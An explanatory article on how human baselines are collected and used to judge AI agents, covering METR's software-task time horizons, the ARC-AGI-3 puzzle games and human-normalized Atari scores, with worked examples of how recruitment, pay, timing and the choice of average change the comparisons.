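# Human baselines for judging the competence of AI agents in hard and adversarial environments

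## What a human baseline is and what it is used for

A human baseline is a record of how often people succeed at the same tasks that researchers give an AI agent, how long they take, and how many moves they use, all under stated conditions. An agent's result is hard to interpret without one. Suppose an agent solves 40% of a set of tasks. If capable people solve 5% of the set after a day's work, the agent has done very well. If people solve all of it, at ten minutes a task, then either the agent lacks something that most people have or the test puts it at some disadvantage. If no person has tried the tasks, the 60% that the agent failed may be tasks that nobody could solve.

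### Agents, environments and baseliners

The word "agent" has no standard definition, according to Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate such systems. OpenAI emphasizes that an agent accomplishes tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic emphasizes that a language model directs its own process and tool use. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, adds that an agent observes the effect of its actions and adapts to it. For comparison with people, it is enough to take what these definitions have in common and call an agent any AI system that acts step by step in an environment towards a goal, whether it is a trained game player or a language model with tools.

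The environment is the game, computer system or simulated world in which people and agents attempt a task. In a hard environment, success is rare without skill, long effort or exploration, but nothing in the environment works against the agent. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes an example, a set of small puzzle games of the same name. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and gets no instructions or stated goal. The foundation checked that a million steps of random play would not beat any level after the introductory one. In an adversarial environment, an opponent, a defender or a task generator acts to make the agent fail. Examples include a chess player looking for the most damaging reply and a program that builds mazes an agent cannot yet solve. Difficulty then depends on how good the adversary is, so anyone reporting a human baseline has to state whom or what the people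 faced.

A baseliner is a person who attempts a task to provide a human baseline. The solve time is the working time a person needs to complete the task successfully. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, draws on more than 800 attempts by baseliners. The baseliners were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and their attempts took 2,529 hours in total.

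Agents acquire skill differently from people. A reinforcement learning agent typically starts by playing more or less at random. The environment returns a reward, such as points or a win, and the training procedure shifts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) towards choices that tend to bring more reward. This repeats for far more rounds than a person could play, often in the same game or family of levels that researchers later use to test the agent.

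A language model agent begins as a network that learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. For models built to reason at length, developers then fine-tune the network on chosen examples of step-by-step reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, as *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) outlines. Engineers then wrap the model in a harness, the code that writes its prompts, calls its tools and runs the loop of reasoning, acting and observing. The harness can determine the result. For example, on a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 environment, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built by a Duke University team.

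### Performance and competence

Performance is the result a person or an agent obtains, and competence is the underlying ability that observers infer from it. The distinction comes from linguistics. For example, a native speaker may blurt out "swimmed" despite knowing how to conjugate the verb. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines to argue for comparisons that allow for each side's constraints.

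Millière and Rathkopf define competence without using the word "know", since it is doubtful whether a machine knows anything in the human sense. Performance is how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can pass an exam without the competence it tests, and a student who panics can fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers studying language models use this distinction almost only to discount successes, and tend to treat failures as evidence that competence is missing. Yet a reasoning model may fail a problem when limited to a short chain of reasoning and solve it when allowed a longer one.

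Human results need the same caution. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving the grid puzzles in the earlier ARC-AGI-1 test, warns that its averages describe paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk at a given rate of pay. Higher pay for correct answers, more time pressure or a broader sample might have changed them. According to the study, answers about human competence, meaning whether any person can in principle solve a puzzle, will probably stay valid longer than its averages.

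### Four uses of a baseline

The least demanding use of a human baseline is to show that somebody can solve the task. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation gave each candidate environment to ten members of the public and kept only those in which at least two people completed every level on their first exposure. Leading language models scored below 1% when the benchmark was released in March 2026, and the human results showed that this was not because the environments were impossible.

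That kind of record shows little about how an ordinary person performs. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the environments holds for its panel as a whole, but individual players vary a great deal. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one environment, sp80, two of ten players finished all six levels and three completed only the first. In another, tu93, nine of ten finished every level.

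Baselines can also be used to rank tasks by difficulty. Kwa and colleagues ordered about 170 tasks by how long they take people, from about a second to 30 hours, and found that the average success rate of AI models fell as the human time rose. The time people need for a new task therefore gives a rough estimate of how hard it will be for agents before any agent has tried it, though tasks of the same human length still differ widely in how hard they are for models.

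Researchers can also use human performance as the unit for reporting an agent's result. On the tasks that METR timed, OpenAI's model o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning that, according to a fitted curve, it had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take skilled people that long. For games, the usual unit is the human-normalized score, where 0 is random play and 1 is the human reference.

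The most demanding use of a human baseline is to test whether an agent has the skill its score suggests. The Duke harness raised Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% in one ARC-AGI-3 environment but left it at 0.0% in another, BP35. Unprepared people had completed every environment in the set, so the 97.1% does not show a general ability to work out unfamiliar games. For this use, the human results have to cover the changed or unfamiliar version of the task as well as the one on which the agent scores well.

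### Which people

In this example, five groups have attempted the same tasks as the earlier agent, which solves 40% of them. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Reference group | Share of tasks solved | The agent's 40% by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, after ten minutes of instruction | 4% | Ten times the human result |
| Typical players, with some months of practice | 25% | Clearly above human level |
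| Professionals | 50% | Somewhat below human level |
| Record holder, the best individual known | 80% | Half the human result |
| Winning team in a competition | 95% | Poor |

Using accurate figures, a developer can call the agent superhuman by comparing it with the novices, and a critic can call it weak by comparing it with the winning team.

Human scores on the same test vary widely depending on who takes it. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected published human scores on tests that AI developers use. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, people with or pursuing doctorates in other fields scored 22%, while specialists in the relevant field scored 70% in one study and 81% in another. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a doctoral student in computer science scored 40% and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%, though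 each score comes from only one person. Groups are also comparable only if they took the same tasks. When the lab placed all its groups on one scale of capability, average people came out above the domain experts because they had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for humans and were long hard for AI, while the skilled groups had taken difficult scientific ones.

Even among professionals, the time a task takes depends heavily on familiarity with the particular work. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real issues from METR's own software and found that they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. An issue that takes a maintainer one hour may therefore count as a 5- to 18-hour task when contractors' times are the baseline. The agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times and worse than expected from the maintainers' times, so contractors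 are the closer human equivalent for that kind of work.

Proposals therefore set the bar at different levels. One framework of "levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), as summarised in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), rates a system competent at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, expert at the 90th and a virtuoso at the 99th. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the median human as the mark for AGI and reserves "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes sampling adults with at least an upper secondary education, in proportion to the population, and reporting what percentage of them a system beats.

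A percentile is more practical than a comparison with the record holder because the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is hard to quantify, as Burnell and colleagues point out, and because a record tends to rise as more people try for it. The right comparison group depends on the purpose. A company deciding whether an agent can take over from its engineers needs a baseline from professionals, while a researcher asking whether an agent lacks an ordinary human ability needs one from untrained people. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) recommends stating which human population serves as the reference. This is the minimum, because a claim of "human-level" performance is nearly meaningless without it.

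### Which quantity

Researchers compare people and agents on success rate, score, elapsed time, number of actions, amount of practice and cost. An agent can match people on one of these measures and differ widely from them on another.

Success rate is the share of tasks completed. A score gives partial credit and may have no upper limit, so in a game with endless bonus points, an agent that never finishes the game could outscore a person who does. Elapsed time matters for practical use, but it reflects equipment as well as ability. Burnell and colleagues treat response speed as a separate quantity partly because it depends on hardware and network connections.

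Counting actions removes hardware from the comparison, which is one reason the ARC Prize Foundation made it the basis of ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark has three human reference points for each environment. The optimal playthrough estimates the fewest actions possible for someone who already understands the game. The best first run combines the fewest actions that any newcomer needed on each level, and the gap between those two figures shows how many extra actions exploration required. The official baseline is less demanding. It uses a performer near the middle of those who completed the level on a first run, so it excludes people who failed the level. The action count also excludes an agent's internal work between moves, so a model can reason at great length before each action without lowering its score.

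The results of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, show how much a comparison with humans depends on the quantity measured. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model scored 62.7% for $26,000 with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% for $19,000 with one that preserves the model's reasoning state between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, a figure that R&D World attributes to the run with the second harness. The agent therefore beat the typical newcomer on actions but cost far more. The cheaper run cost about $345 for each of the 55 environments in that test set, while the foundation paid its human players $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session covering several environments, plus $5 for each one solved.

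Practice is the hardest thing to equalise between humans and AI agents. The human players had never seen the ARC-AGI-3 environments before, but they had a lifetime of experience with objects, space and other people's intentions. Researchers can count a reinforcement learning agent's rounds of training, but outsiders often cannot tell what a language model was trained on. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles, it noticed that the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number code, although the prompt had not named the test or explained the code. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training had included a lot of ARC material.

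## How human solve times and scores are collected

To make a human baseline, researchers have to decide whom to recruit, what help the recruits may use, how to pay them, when to stop the clock and what to do about people who fail. METR has published a good deal about how it made these decisions for its software tasks. For the 2025 time-horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues combined three sets:

- HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, computer security and general reasoning, which take people between a minute and 30 hours.
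- RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each.
- SWAA (software atomic actions) supplied 66 single steps that take seconds, such as choosing the file most likely to contain a password.

### Recruiting baseliners

METR wants times from the sort of people who would do the task at work. In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, the METR researcher who managed the development of HCAST, said that timing people picked at random off the street would not be very useful because they do not do such tasks in the real world.

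The HCAST team found its baseliners mainly through the professional networks of METR's employees, according to *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of the method. These baseliners typically had more than three years' experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. In total, 140 people made 563 attempts, about four each. A METR recruitment notice, *Contractor Software Engineers*, also mentions a paid assessment task that METR expected to take between 15 minutes and eight hours. Staff then matched people to tasks by hand. Rein acknowledged that this could go wrong, because someone with the right background might never have used the one tool a task depended on. For the SWAA tasks, METR timed its own employees.

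Solve times come from people who already have the relevant expertise, so they are a poor guide to how rare a skill is. Filan pointed out that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, and that solving a simple differential equation may take about as long for someone who knows how, though most people would call the equation harder. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out of the measure. Other tests already show that AI models can answer questions that few people can, while the same models fail at longer jobs that many people find routine. Solve time is meant to capture something closer to the number of steps a job needs.

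### Instructions, tools and AI assistance

METR generally gives baseliners the same instructions and tools as the agents. For HCAST, people worked on Vivaria, the same software platform the agents used, and every task could be done by typing commands and editing text. The instructions ran from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, often with code, data or documentation to start from. Baseliners had no practice on the task. METR wanted people who knew the field but had no inside knowledge of the project.

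The HCAST baseliners also recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could check for cheating, including the use of AI tools that METR had disallowed. Kwa and colleagues discarded attempts in which they found such use. If a person hands part of a task to a language model, the solve time is no longer for a human alone, and researchers who use it to judge another model are partly comparing AI with AI.

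RE-Bench, by contrast, let its baseliners use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues warn may have raised the human scores. Whether to allow the tools depends on the purpose of the baseline. Researchers who want to know what people can do unaided need to ban them and check that the ban holds. A company that wants to know whether an agent would outperform its engineers, who already use AI, needs the assisted result. That baseline also needs to include the date and the names of the tools, since the same engineers may be faster a year later with better tools.

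### Pay and giving up

METR's recruitment notice offers a base rate of $100 an hour and two bonuses. Anyone who succeeds at the task earns an extra $50 for each hour that baseliners take on average. The fastest successful person earns a further $100 for each of those hours. On tasks with a continuous score, the $100 bonus goes to the person with the highest score instead.

Suppose baseliners take four hours on average. The fastest to succeed finishes in two hours and earns $200 in base pay and $600 in bonuses. Another succeeds in six hours and earns $600 in base pay and a $200 bonus. Both receive $800, but the first makes $400 an hour and the second about $133. Someone who gives up after an hour receives $100 and can start another task.

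The scheme therefore rewards speed if baseliners have other paid work to move on to. It also rewards giving up on tasks that look difficult. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it encouraged contractors to guess quickly or stop early and move to tasks where they expected to earn more. METR paid for up to eight hours per task and encouraged people to drop tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time, because it wanted as many successful attempts as possible. Reviewers of the recordings also saw people give up on tasks that seemed within their abilities, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted.

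### Timing

A solve time depends on when the clock starts. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task might contain as little as two and a half minutes of work on the problem itself. Across the tasks, people also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know, such as how to forward a network port.

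This overhead matters less on a task of several hours, but it would make up most of the measured time on a two-second task. METR therefore built a separate web application for SWAA. Its timer starts after the person has read the general instructions and stops as soon as they respond. People could answer each multiple-choice question only once, so they couldn't keep clicking until they were right. On fill-in-the-blank questions, they could keep trying until they got the answer or skipped it. METR timed each multiple-choice task four times and each fill-in-the-blank task three times. It dropped five of the original 71 tasks because more than one baseliner had failed them.

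### Grading

On HCAST, a program scores each attempt from 0 to 1. Many tasks allow only a 0 or a 1. For the others, METR sets a target score in advance, which the baseliner tries to reach. METR counts an agent as successful only if it reaches the same target.

RE-Bench fixes the time and measures the score. Baseliners had eight hours to score as high as they could, and Kwa and colleagues required agents to match the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. These tasks count as eight-hour tasks because the designers chose that limit; nobody measured how long it takes to reach the required score. This design suits open-ended problems, such as making a program run as fast as possible, which have no finishing point.

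Automatic grading limits baselines to tasks where a program can detect success. In a small experiment on issues from its own software, METR used human graders instead. They gave 1 to a fix that could go straight into the code, 0.75 to one with only minor flaws, 0.25 to one that needed changes first and 0 to one that needed fundamental rework. When the people who maintain the code graded the same work, their scores had correlations of 88% to 91%, while the figure for contractors was 50% to 60%. Contractors also took an average of eight minutes to grade each attempt, compared with three and a half for maintainers. A baseline that relies on human judgement therefore needs skilled graders as well as skilled baseliners, and someone has to check that the graders agree.

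### Failed and unfinished attempts

People often failed METR's longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues report that 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench together succeeded. In an appendix, they report the same 286 successes out of roughly 460 attempts on HCAST alone. Depending on the count, about 49% or 38% of attempts did not produce a solve time. On the very short SWAA tasks, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded.

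METR calculates a single time for each HCAST task by taking the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times and ignoring failed attempts. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. One very slow person raises it less than they would raise the ordinary average, which suits solve times because a few people take far longer than the others.

Suppose five people try a task. Three succeed, in 2, 3 and 6 hours, and the organisers stop the other two at 8 hours. The geometric mean of the successful times is the cube root of 36 (2 × 3 × 6), or about 3.3 hours. Several other ways of summarising the same five attempts give different solve times.

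| Method | Time for the task |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the three successes | 3.3 hours |
| Ordinary average of the three successes | 3.7 hours |
| Geometric mean of all five, counting the two stopped attempts as 8 hours | 4.7 hours, at the least |
| Median of all five | 6 hours |
| Average time if people finish at a constant rate | 9 hours |

The median is 6 hours because the third-fastest of the five people took that long, and it would be the same however much longer the two slowest needed. The last row comes from a simple form of survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a study ends before every patient has recovered or died. The five people worked for 27 hours in total and completed the task three times, or once per nine hours of work.

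Ignoring failed attempts underestimates solve times most on hard tasks. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* compares two tasks, one that takes people 1 to 10 hours and another that takes 1 to 100 hours, with every time in each range equally likely. If attempts end at eight hours, the successes on both tasks are spread evenly between 1 and 8 hours, and the recorded time, a geometric mean, is about 4 hours for both. Without the limit, it would be about 5 hours for the easier task and 38 hours for the harder one. The recorded data for the two tasks differ only in the success rate, which is about 78% for the easier task and 7% for the harder one.

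Kwa and colleagues accept that their method underestimates how long tasks take, especially long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded. They used it because working out how the chance of success rises with time on every task would have needed many more attempts. Many failures also seemed to be poor evidence about the task, because the person lacked a particular piece of knowledge or just stopped. Rein similarly told Filan that a success proves someone can do the task in the recorded time, whereas a failure can have many causes.

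Survival analysis does not fully solve this problem because it assumes that people who stop are no different from those still working at that point. This is reasonable when the organisers stop everyone at eight hours, but not when someone quits after 40 minutes because they can see that they are stuck. METR's data contain both kinds of failure. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), a later METR comparison of different fields, did adjust task lengths upwards where human success rates were known to be low.

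Kwa and colleagues also tried scoring the baseliners as if they were an AI model, counting every failure. This gave a time horizon of about 90 minutes, compared with 110 minutes for the o3 model. A figure of about eight hours might have been expected, since METR paid people for up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues think the pay scheme made the human figure artificially low, so they do not conclude that o3 was better than their baseliners. METR had set out to collect the times of successful attempts, so its data cannot show how often people would succeed if they had good reason to persist.

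### Estimated times and the cost of long tasks

METR estimated the solve times of 21 tasks in the original suite because nobody had completed them under baseline conditions. It based the estimates on similar tasks with measured times and on quality-assurance runs, in which someone works through a task to check that it functions. METR confirmed that each task could be completed by at least one person, but left many of these attempts out of the baseline because its own staff had made them or the conditions were different.

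Estimates of human solve times have become more important as METR has added longer tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Only 5 of the 31 had measured human times, compared with 6 of the earlier 14. The update also revised the human time estimates for 26 tasks.

Estimates were sometimes far from measured times on another set of tasks, SWE-bench Verified, which contains real problems from public software projects. Annotators had estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues asked their own baseliners to try four problems estimated at under 15 minutes, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two attempts at problems estimated at one to four hours both took between two and three hours, within that range.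 Seven attempts are too few to measure the error precisely, but the large errors were on the shorter problems, where learning the code takes up more of the total time.

The HCAST contributor describes a different source of error. Nobody completed the contributor's task under baseline conditions, so METR based its estimate mainly on the hours reported by a playtester the contributor had hired. Both earned more if the playtester reported more hours. The contributor is confident the report was honest but uneasy about the incentive. METR's data also give 18 hours for the easy version of this task and 10 for the hard version, which cannot both be right.

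When the contributor repeated METR's analysis without the tasks whose human solve times were estimated, the overall trend hardly changed. This may be because METR's estimates were good. It may also be because models in early 2025 failed almost all of these tasks, so listing one as 10 hours or 18 made little difference. If so, the unchanged trend doesn't show that the estimates are accurate enough for judging agents that now complete tasks of this length.

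Measured times for long tasks are scarce because they are expensive. Rein estimated that the HCAST baselines cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. One of the paper's authors told the contributor that METR had spent over $150,000 on baselining, not counting rewards for new tasks or the baselining infrastructure. Longer tasks need more specialised people, who charge more and fail more often. At $100 an hour, one attempt at a task that takes a working month of 167 hours would cost $16,700 before bonuses. If half the attempts succeed, three measured times would cost about $100,000 for that task. METR is considering tasks from work that people have already done, which might come with a record of how long it took.

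Cost also affects which tasks researchers choose. Very few of METR's tasks punish a single mistake, and Kwa and colleagues say this is partly to keep baselines affordable. If one mistake can ruin hours of work, more attempts fail, so each successful baseline costs more. Real work is often less forgiving, particularly against an opponent, as in chess, where one blunder can lose the game. The tasks with the cheapest baselines are therefore unlikely to be the most adversarial.

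### Contractors and maintainers

In the same experiment with human graders, METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. This range is based on only four issues that had times for both groups.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Grade of the contractor's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1.0 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| 9-2 (the contractor had a slightly different version) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1.0 |
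| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

Three of the four issues took a maintainer five minutes. A newcomer who needs an hour to find their way around the code will look extremely slow on a five-minute issue, but much less slow on one that takes a maintainer two days. The ratio of contractor time to maintainer time is indeed smallest for issue 8, the longest of the four. But the contractor's fix for that issue was not good enough to use, so a proper fix would have taken longer than 113 minutes. Four issues are too few to establish a general conversion rate between contractor and maintainer times.

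Contractors struggled because they often had to look up the tools and methods the project used. The AI models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the code. Issue 11 required only simple comments in ten files, but no model managed it in about 30 attempts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours, not as one that would take an experienced employee that long. An agent that does as well as the contractor might therefore save a company two hours of a newcomer's time but only a few minutes of an expert's.

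### Are METR's baseliners a good enough sample?

Witkin argues that METR's sample is far too small and too biased to support conclusions about software engineers in general, let alone humans. He says the 286 successful attempts average about three for each of the 97 HCAST tasks, and that many were by the same people, all from one social network. He also objects to paying people by the hour, because those who take longer earn more.

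The figure of three successes per task is slightly low. Since 21 of the tasks have only estimates, the 286 successes belong to 76 tasks, an average of nearly four each. But they are probably not evenly spread, as Witkin says, and the hard tasks are likely to have fewer. His objection to the pay also has some merit. In the example with a four-hour average, the slow worker and the fast one both earned $800, so someone with no other work to do would lose nothing by taking longer. The bonuses reduce the incentive to work slowly but don't remove it.

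In a post on the limitations of its method, METR (2026) answers several criticisms of this kind, though it does not mention Witkin. It agrees that the baseliners are not typical and says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. It also agrees that the choice of method matters, since survival analysis would lengthen the estimated task times and using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would add about 25%. METR thinks different conventions could change its time horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. Its main defence is that the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors in individual times have little effect on the long-run trend.

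The 25% figure allows a rough estimate of how precise the times are. If solve times follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), as Kwa and colleagues say they roughly do, the ordinary average exceeds the geometric mean by a factor of e^(σ²/2), where σ is the spread of the logarithms. Setting this factor to 1.25 gives σ ≈ 0.67, so individuals commonly differ from the typical time by a factor of about two. With three people, the standard error is 0.67 divided by √3, or 0.39, which is a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. A task recorded as four hours could easily be a three-hour or a six-hour task for this group of people, so the estimate can distinguish it from a ten-minute task but not from a five-hour one.

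That calculation accounts only for chance differences between baseliners, not for how METR found them. Witkin is right that the times do not describe the average engineer, but METR's target is a skilled professional who is new to the project, and its recruits fit that description reasonably well. The greater weakness is in the longest tasks, where most of the times are estimates and the measured ones leave out every failure. In its post, METR reports a similar concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that consistent errors in the length of long tasks could have distorted its picture of how much AI progress sped up in 2025.

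### What developers should report

Other researchers can judge a baseline only if its makers publish these details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations in the documents that AI companies publish about their models. Under the standard, developers should report the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also describe the test conditions, including what resources people could use and any differences from the AI's conditions. If they summarise the human results with something other than an average or the statistic they use for the model, they should explain why. The choice of statistic matters because the five attempts could be summarised as anything from 3.3 to 9 hours.

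The standard also covers evaluations that have no human baseline. For these, developers should explain why a comparison with people would be inappropriate or impractical, and give readers another reference point. If they use expert judgement, they should describe how they obtained it. The same rule would be useful for estimated solve times, which can look just like measured ones in a table.

METR's publications cover most of these items, so Witkin and the HCAST contributor could examine its method closely. Developers have been less consistent. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three companies' model reports from spring 2025 with the full standard. All three reports contained several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

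## Scaling game scores to human play

Most games award points instead of a pass or a fail, and 1,000 points may be excellent in one game and poor in another. To combine results from many games, researchers rescale each score to show how it compares with a person's.

### The human-normalized score

The usual formula is:

human-normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

"Agent" is the agent's average score in the game, "Random" is the average score of a program that presses buttons at random, and "Human" is the score of the human reference. The formula subtracts the random score from the other two because many games give a few points to any player. It then divides the agent's gain over random play by the human's, so random play scores 0 and the human reference scores 1, or 100%.

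Suppose random play earns 100 points, a human tester earns 1,100 and an agent earns 2,100. The agent beats random play by 2,000 points and the tester beats it by 1,000, so the agent scores 200%. If the reference is instead a record of 10,100 points, which is 10,000 above random play, the agent scores 20%.

The score also becomes unreliable when the person barely beats random play. If the tester in this example had earned only 110 points, the agent's score would be 20,000%, mostly because of the tester's poor result.

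### The Atari reference

The score became standard through work on games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent called DQN (deep Q-network) on 49 of these games, using only the screen images and the game score. According to *GDI* (2021), a paper on training methods, DQN was the first algorithm to reach human-level control in many of them.

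The human scores came from a professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours. The tester then played about 20 rounds of at most five minutes each, without sound and without pausing, saving or reloading, and the average score became the human reference. In Breakout, random play earned 1.7 points, the tester about 32 and DQN about 401, which gives DQN a human-normalized score of 1,327%. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must explore for a long time before earning any points, DQN scored 0%.

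Researchers later extended the set to 57 games. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human reference on all of them, and its developers called this superhuman. Some margins were small. In Skiing, where the score is a negative number based on time, random play gets about −17,098 and the human reference is −4,337. *Agent57* (2020) reports a score of −4,203 for the agent, with a spread of 608 points either way, which gives a human-normalized score of about 101%.

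Agent57 also needed far more practice than the tester. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which introduced a successor called MEME, lists scores at different stages of training. In Alien, where the human reference is about 7,100 points, Agent57 scored about 3,100 after a billion frames and 253,000 after 90 billion. At the console's 60 frames a second, a billion frames is 193 days of continuous play and 90 billion is more than 47 years. MEME scored about 41,000 in Alien after 200 million frames, or 39 days.

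### World records as the reference

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), Toromanoff and colleagues argue that the usual human reference is close to a beginner's level, so claims of superhuman performance based on it are misleading. They found world records for 58 of the 61 games they studied and put them on the usual human-normalized scale. The median record was about 4,400% and the mean about 99,300%. Rainbow, an agent that combines six extensions of DQN, had a median of 200% and a mean of 800%. In a typical game, it comfortably beat the tester but remained far below the best human players.

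*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) collected human world records for all 57 games and likewise concluded that agents were far from superhuman. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) proposes counting the games in which an agent equals or beats the world record. Each game counts at most once, so an enormous score in one game adds no more than a narrow win in another.

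Records are an imperfect reference too, because a record holder may be able to keep collecting points for hours, while the tester had to stop after five minutes. Part of the gap between their scores therefore comes from the length of play. Researchers can use the tester's score to judge whether an agent plays better than a competent person who is fairly new to the game, but they need the record to claim that it plays better than any human.

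### Averaging over many games

Researchers usually report one figure for the whole set of games, and whether an agent appears to be above human level can depend on which average they use. Suppose an agent has these human-normalized scores on eight games: 0%, 20%, 60%, 80%, 100%, 160%, 400% and 3,180%.

| Summary | Result | How it is calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 500% | Add all eight scores and divide by eight |
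| Median | 90% | Take the midpoint of the fourth and fifth scores |
| Interquartile mean | 100% | Drop the top and bottom quarters and average the rest |
| Capped mean | 70% | Count every score above 100% as 100%, then take the mean |

The mean comes mostly from one game. If the agent doubled its score there, the mean would rise to about 898% and the other three figures would stay the same. The median depends only on the games in the middle, so it would not change if the agent failed completely at the three games below them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean, which uses more of the data than the median and is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean, but ignores the worst quarter of the results. The capped mean reflects those failures, since the agent cannot make up for them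 by doing extremely well elsewhere.

None of these summaries shows how much an agent's results vary within a game. MEME averaged about 87,800 points in Bank Heist after a billion frames, with a spread of about 104,600, so some of its results must have been far below the average.

### Two hours of Atari

The Atari 100k test gives agents about as much practice as the human tester had. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues introduced it in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019). An agent may take 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the agent gets 400,000 frames per game, or about an hour and 51 minutes of play.

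The BBF agent scores well above the human reference, roughly level with it or slightly below it, depending on the average. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando Ceron and colleagues, 2023) reports a mean of 225% for BBF, an interquartile mean of about 105% and a median of 92%. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) reports a mean of 243% and a median of 129% for its agent, both above the human reference.

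These agents learn from about as much play as the tester, but under quite different conditions. An agent can train many times on a recording of the same moment, and the two-hour limit does not restrict its computing time. The tester, however, already knew what ladders, keys and enemies usually do in games. The 26 games, which do not include Montezuma's Revenge, are also easier overall than the full set because Kaiser and colleagues chose games that existing agents could already learn.

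### Who played ARC-AGI-3

Researchers have spent years adjusting their agents to the same Atari games. ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions, is meant to test how well a player copes with a game it has never seen. The ARC Prize Foundation published 25 of the 135 environments as a demonstration and keeps the other 110 private, half for testing companies' models and half for its competition. The private environments are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

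*ARC-AGI-3* reports 2,893 attempts by 486 people on 414 candidate environments. Participants came to a test centre in San Francisco and each tried about nine environments per session. They had one attempt at each environment but could restart the current level. Staff asked them to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. According to ARC Prize, nobody told them the games had anything to do with testing AI.

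The foundation excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort, apparently because they had misunderstood the bonus for solving one. It also counted a session as an attempt only if it contained more than 30 actions. Both rules remove some poor results from the human data. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, so many failures may be cases where people gave up, as with METR's software tasks.

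### The scoring rule

The benchmark's score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, and the foundation calculates it one level at a time. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions used by the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed the level, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts. For example, if four people finished in 14, 18, 20 and 31 actions, the baseline is 20.

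The agent's score for a completed level is (baseline / agent's actions)², up to 115%. A level it does not complete scores zero.

| Agent's actions, with a baseline of 20 | Level score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 25 | 64% |
| 20 | 100% |
| 18 | 115% (123% without the cap) |
| 10 | 115% (400% without the cap) |

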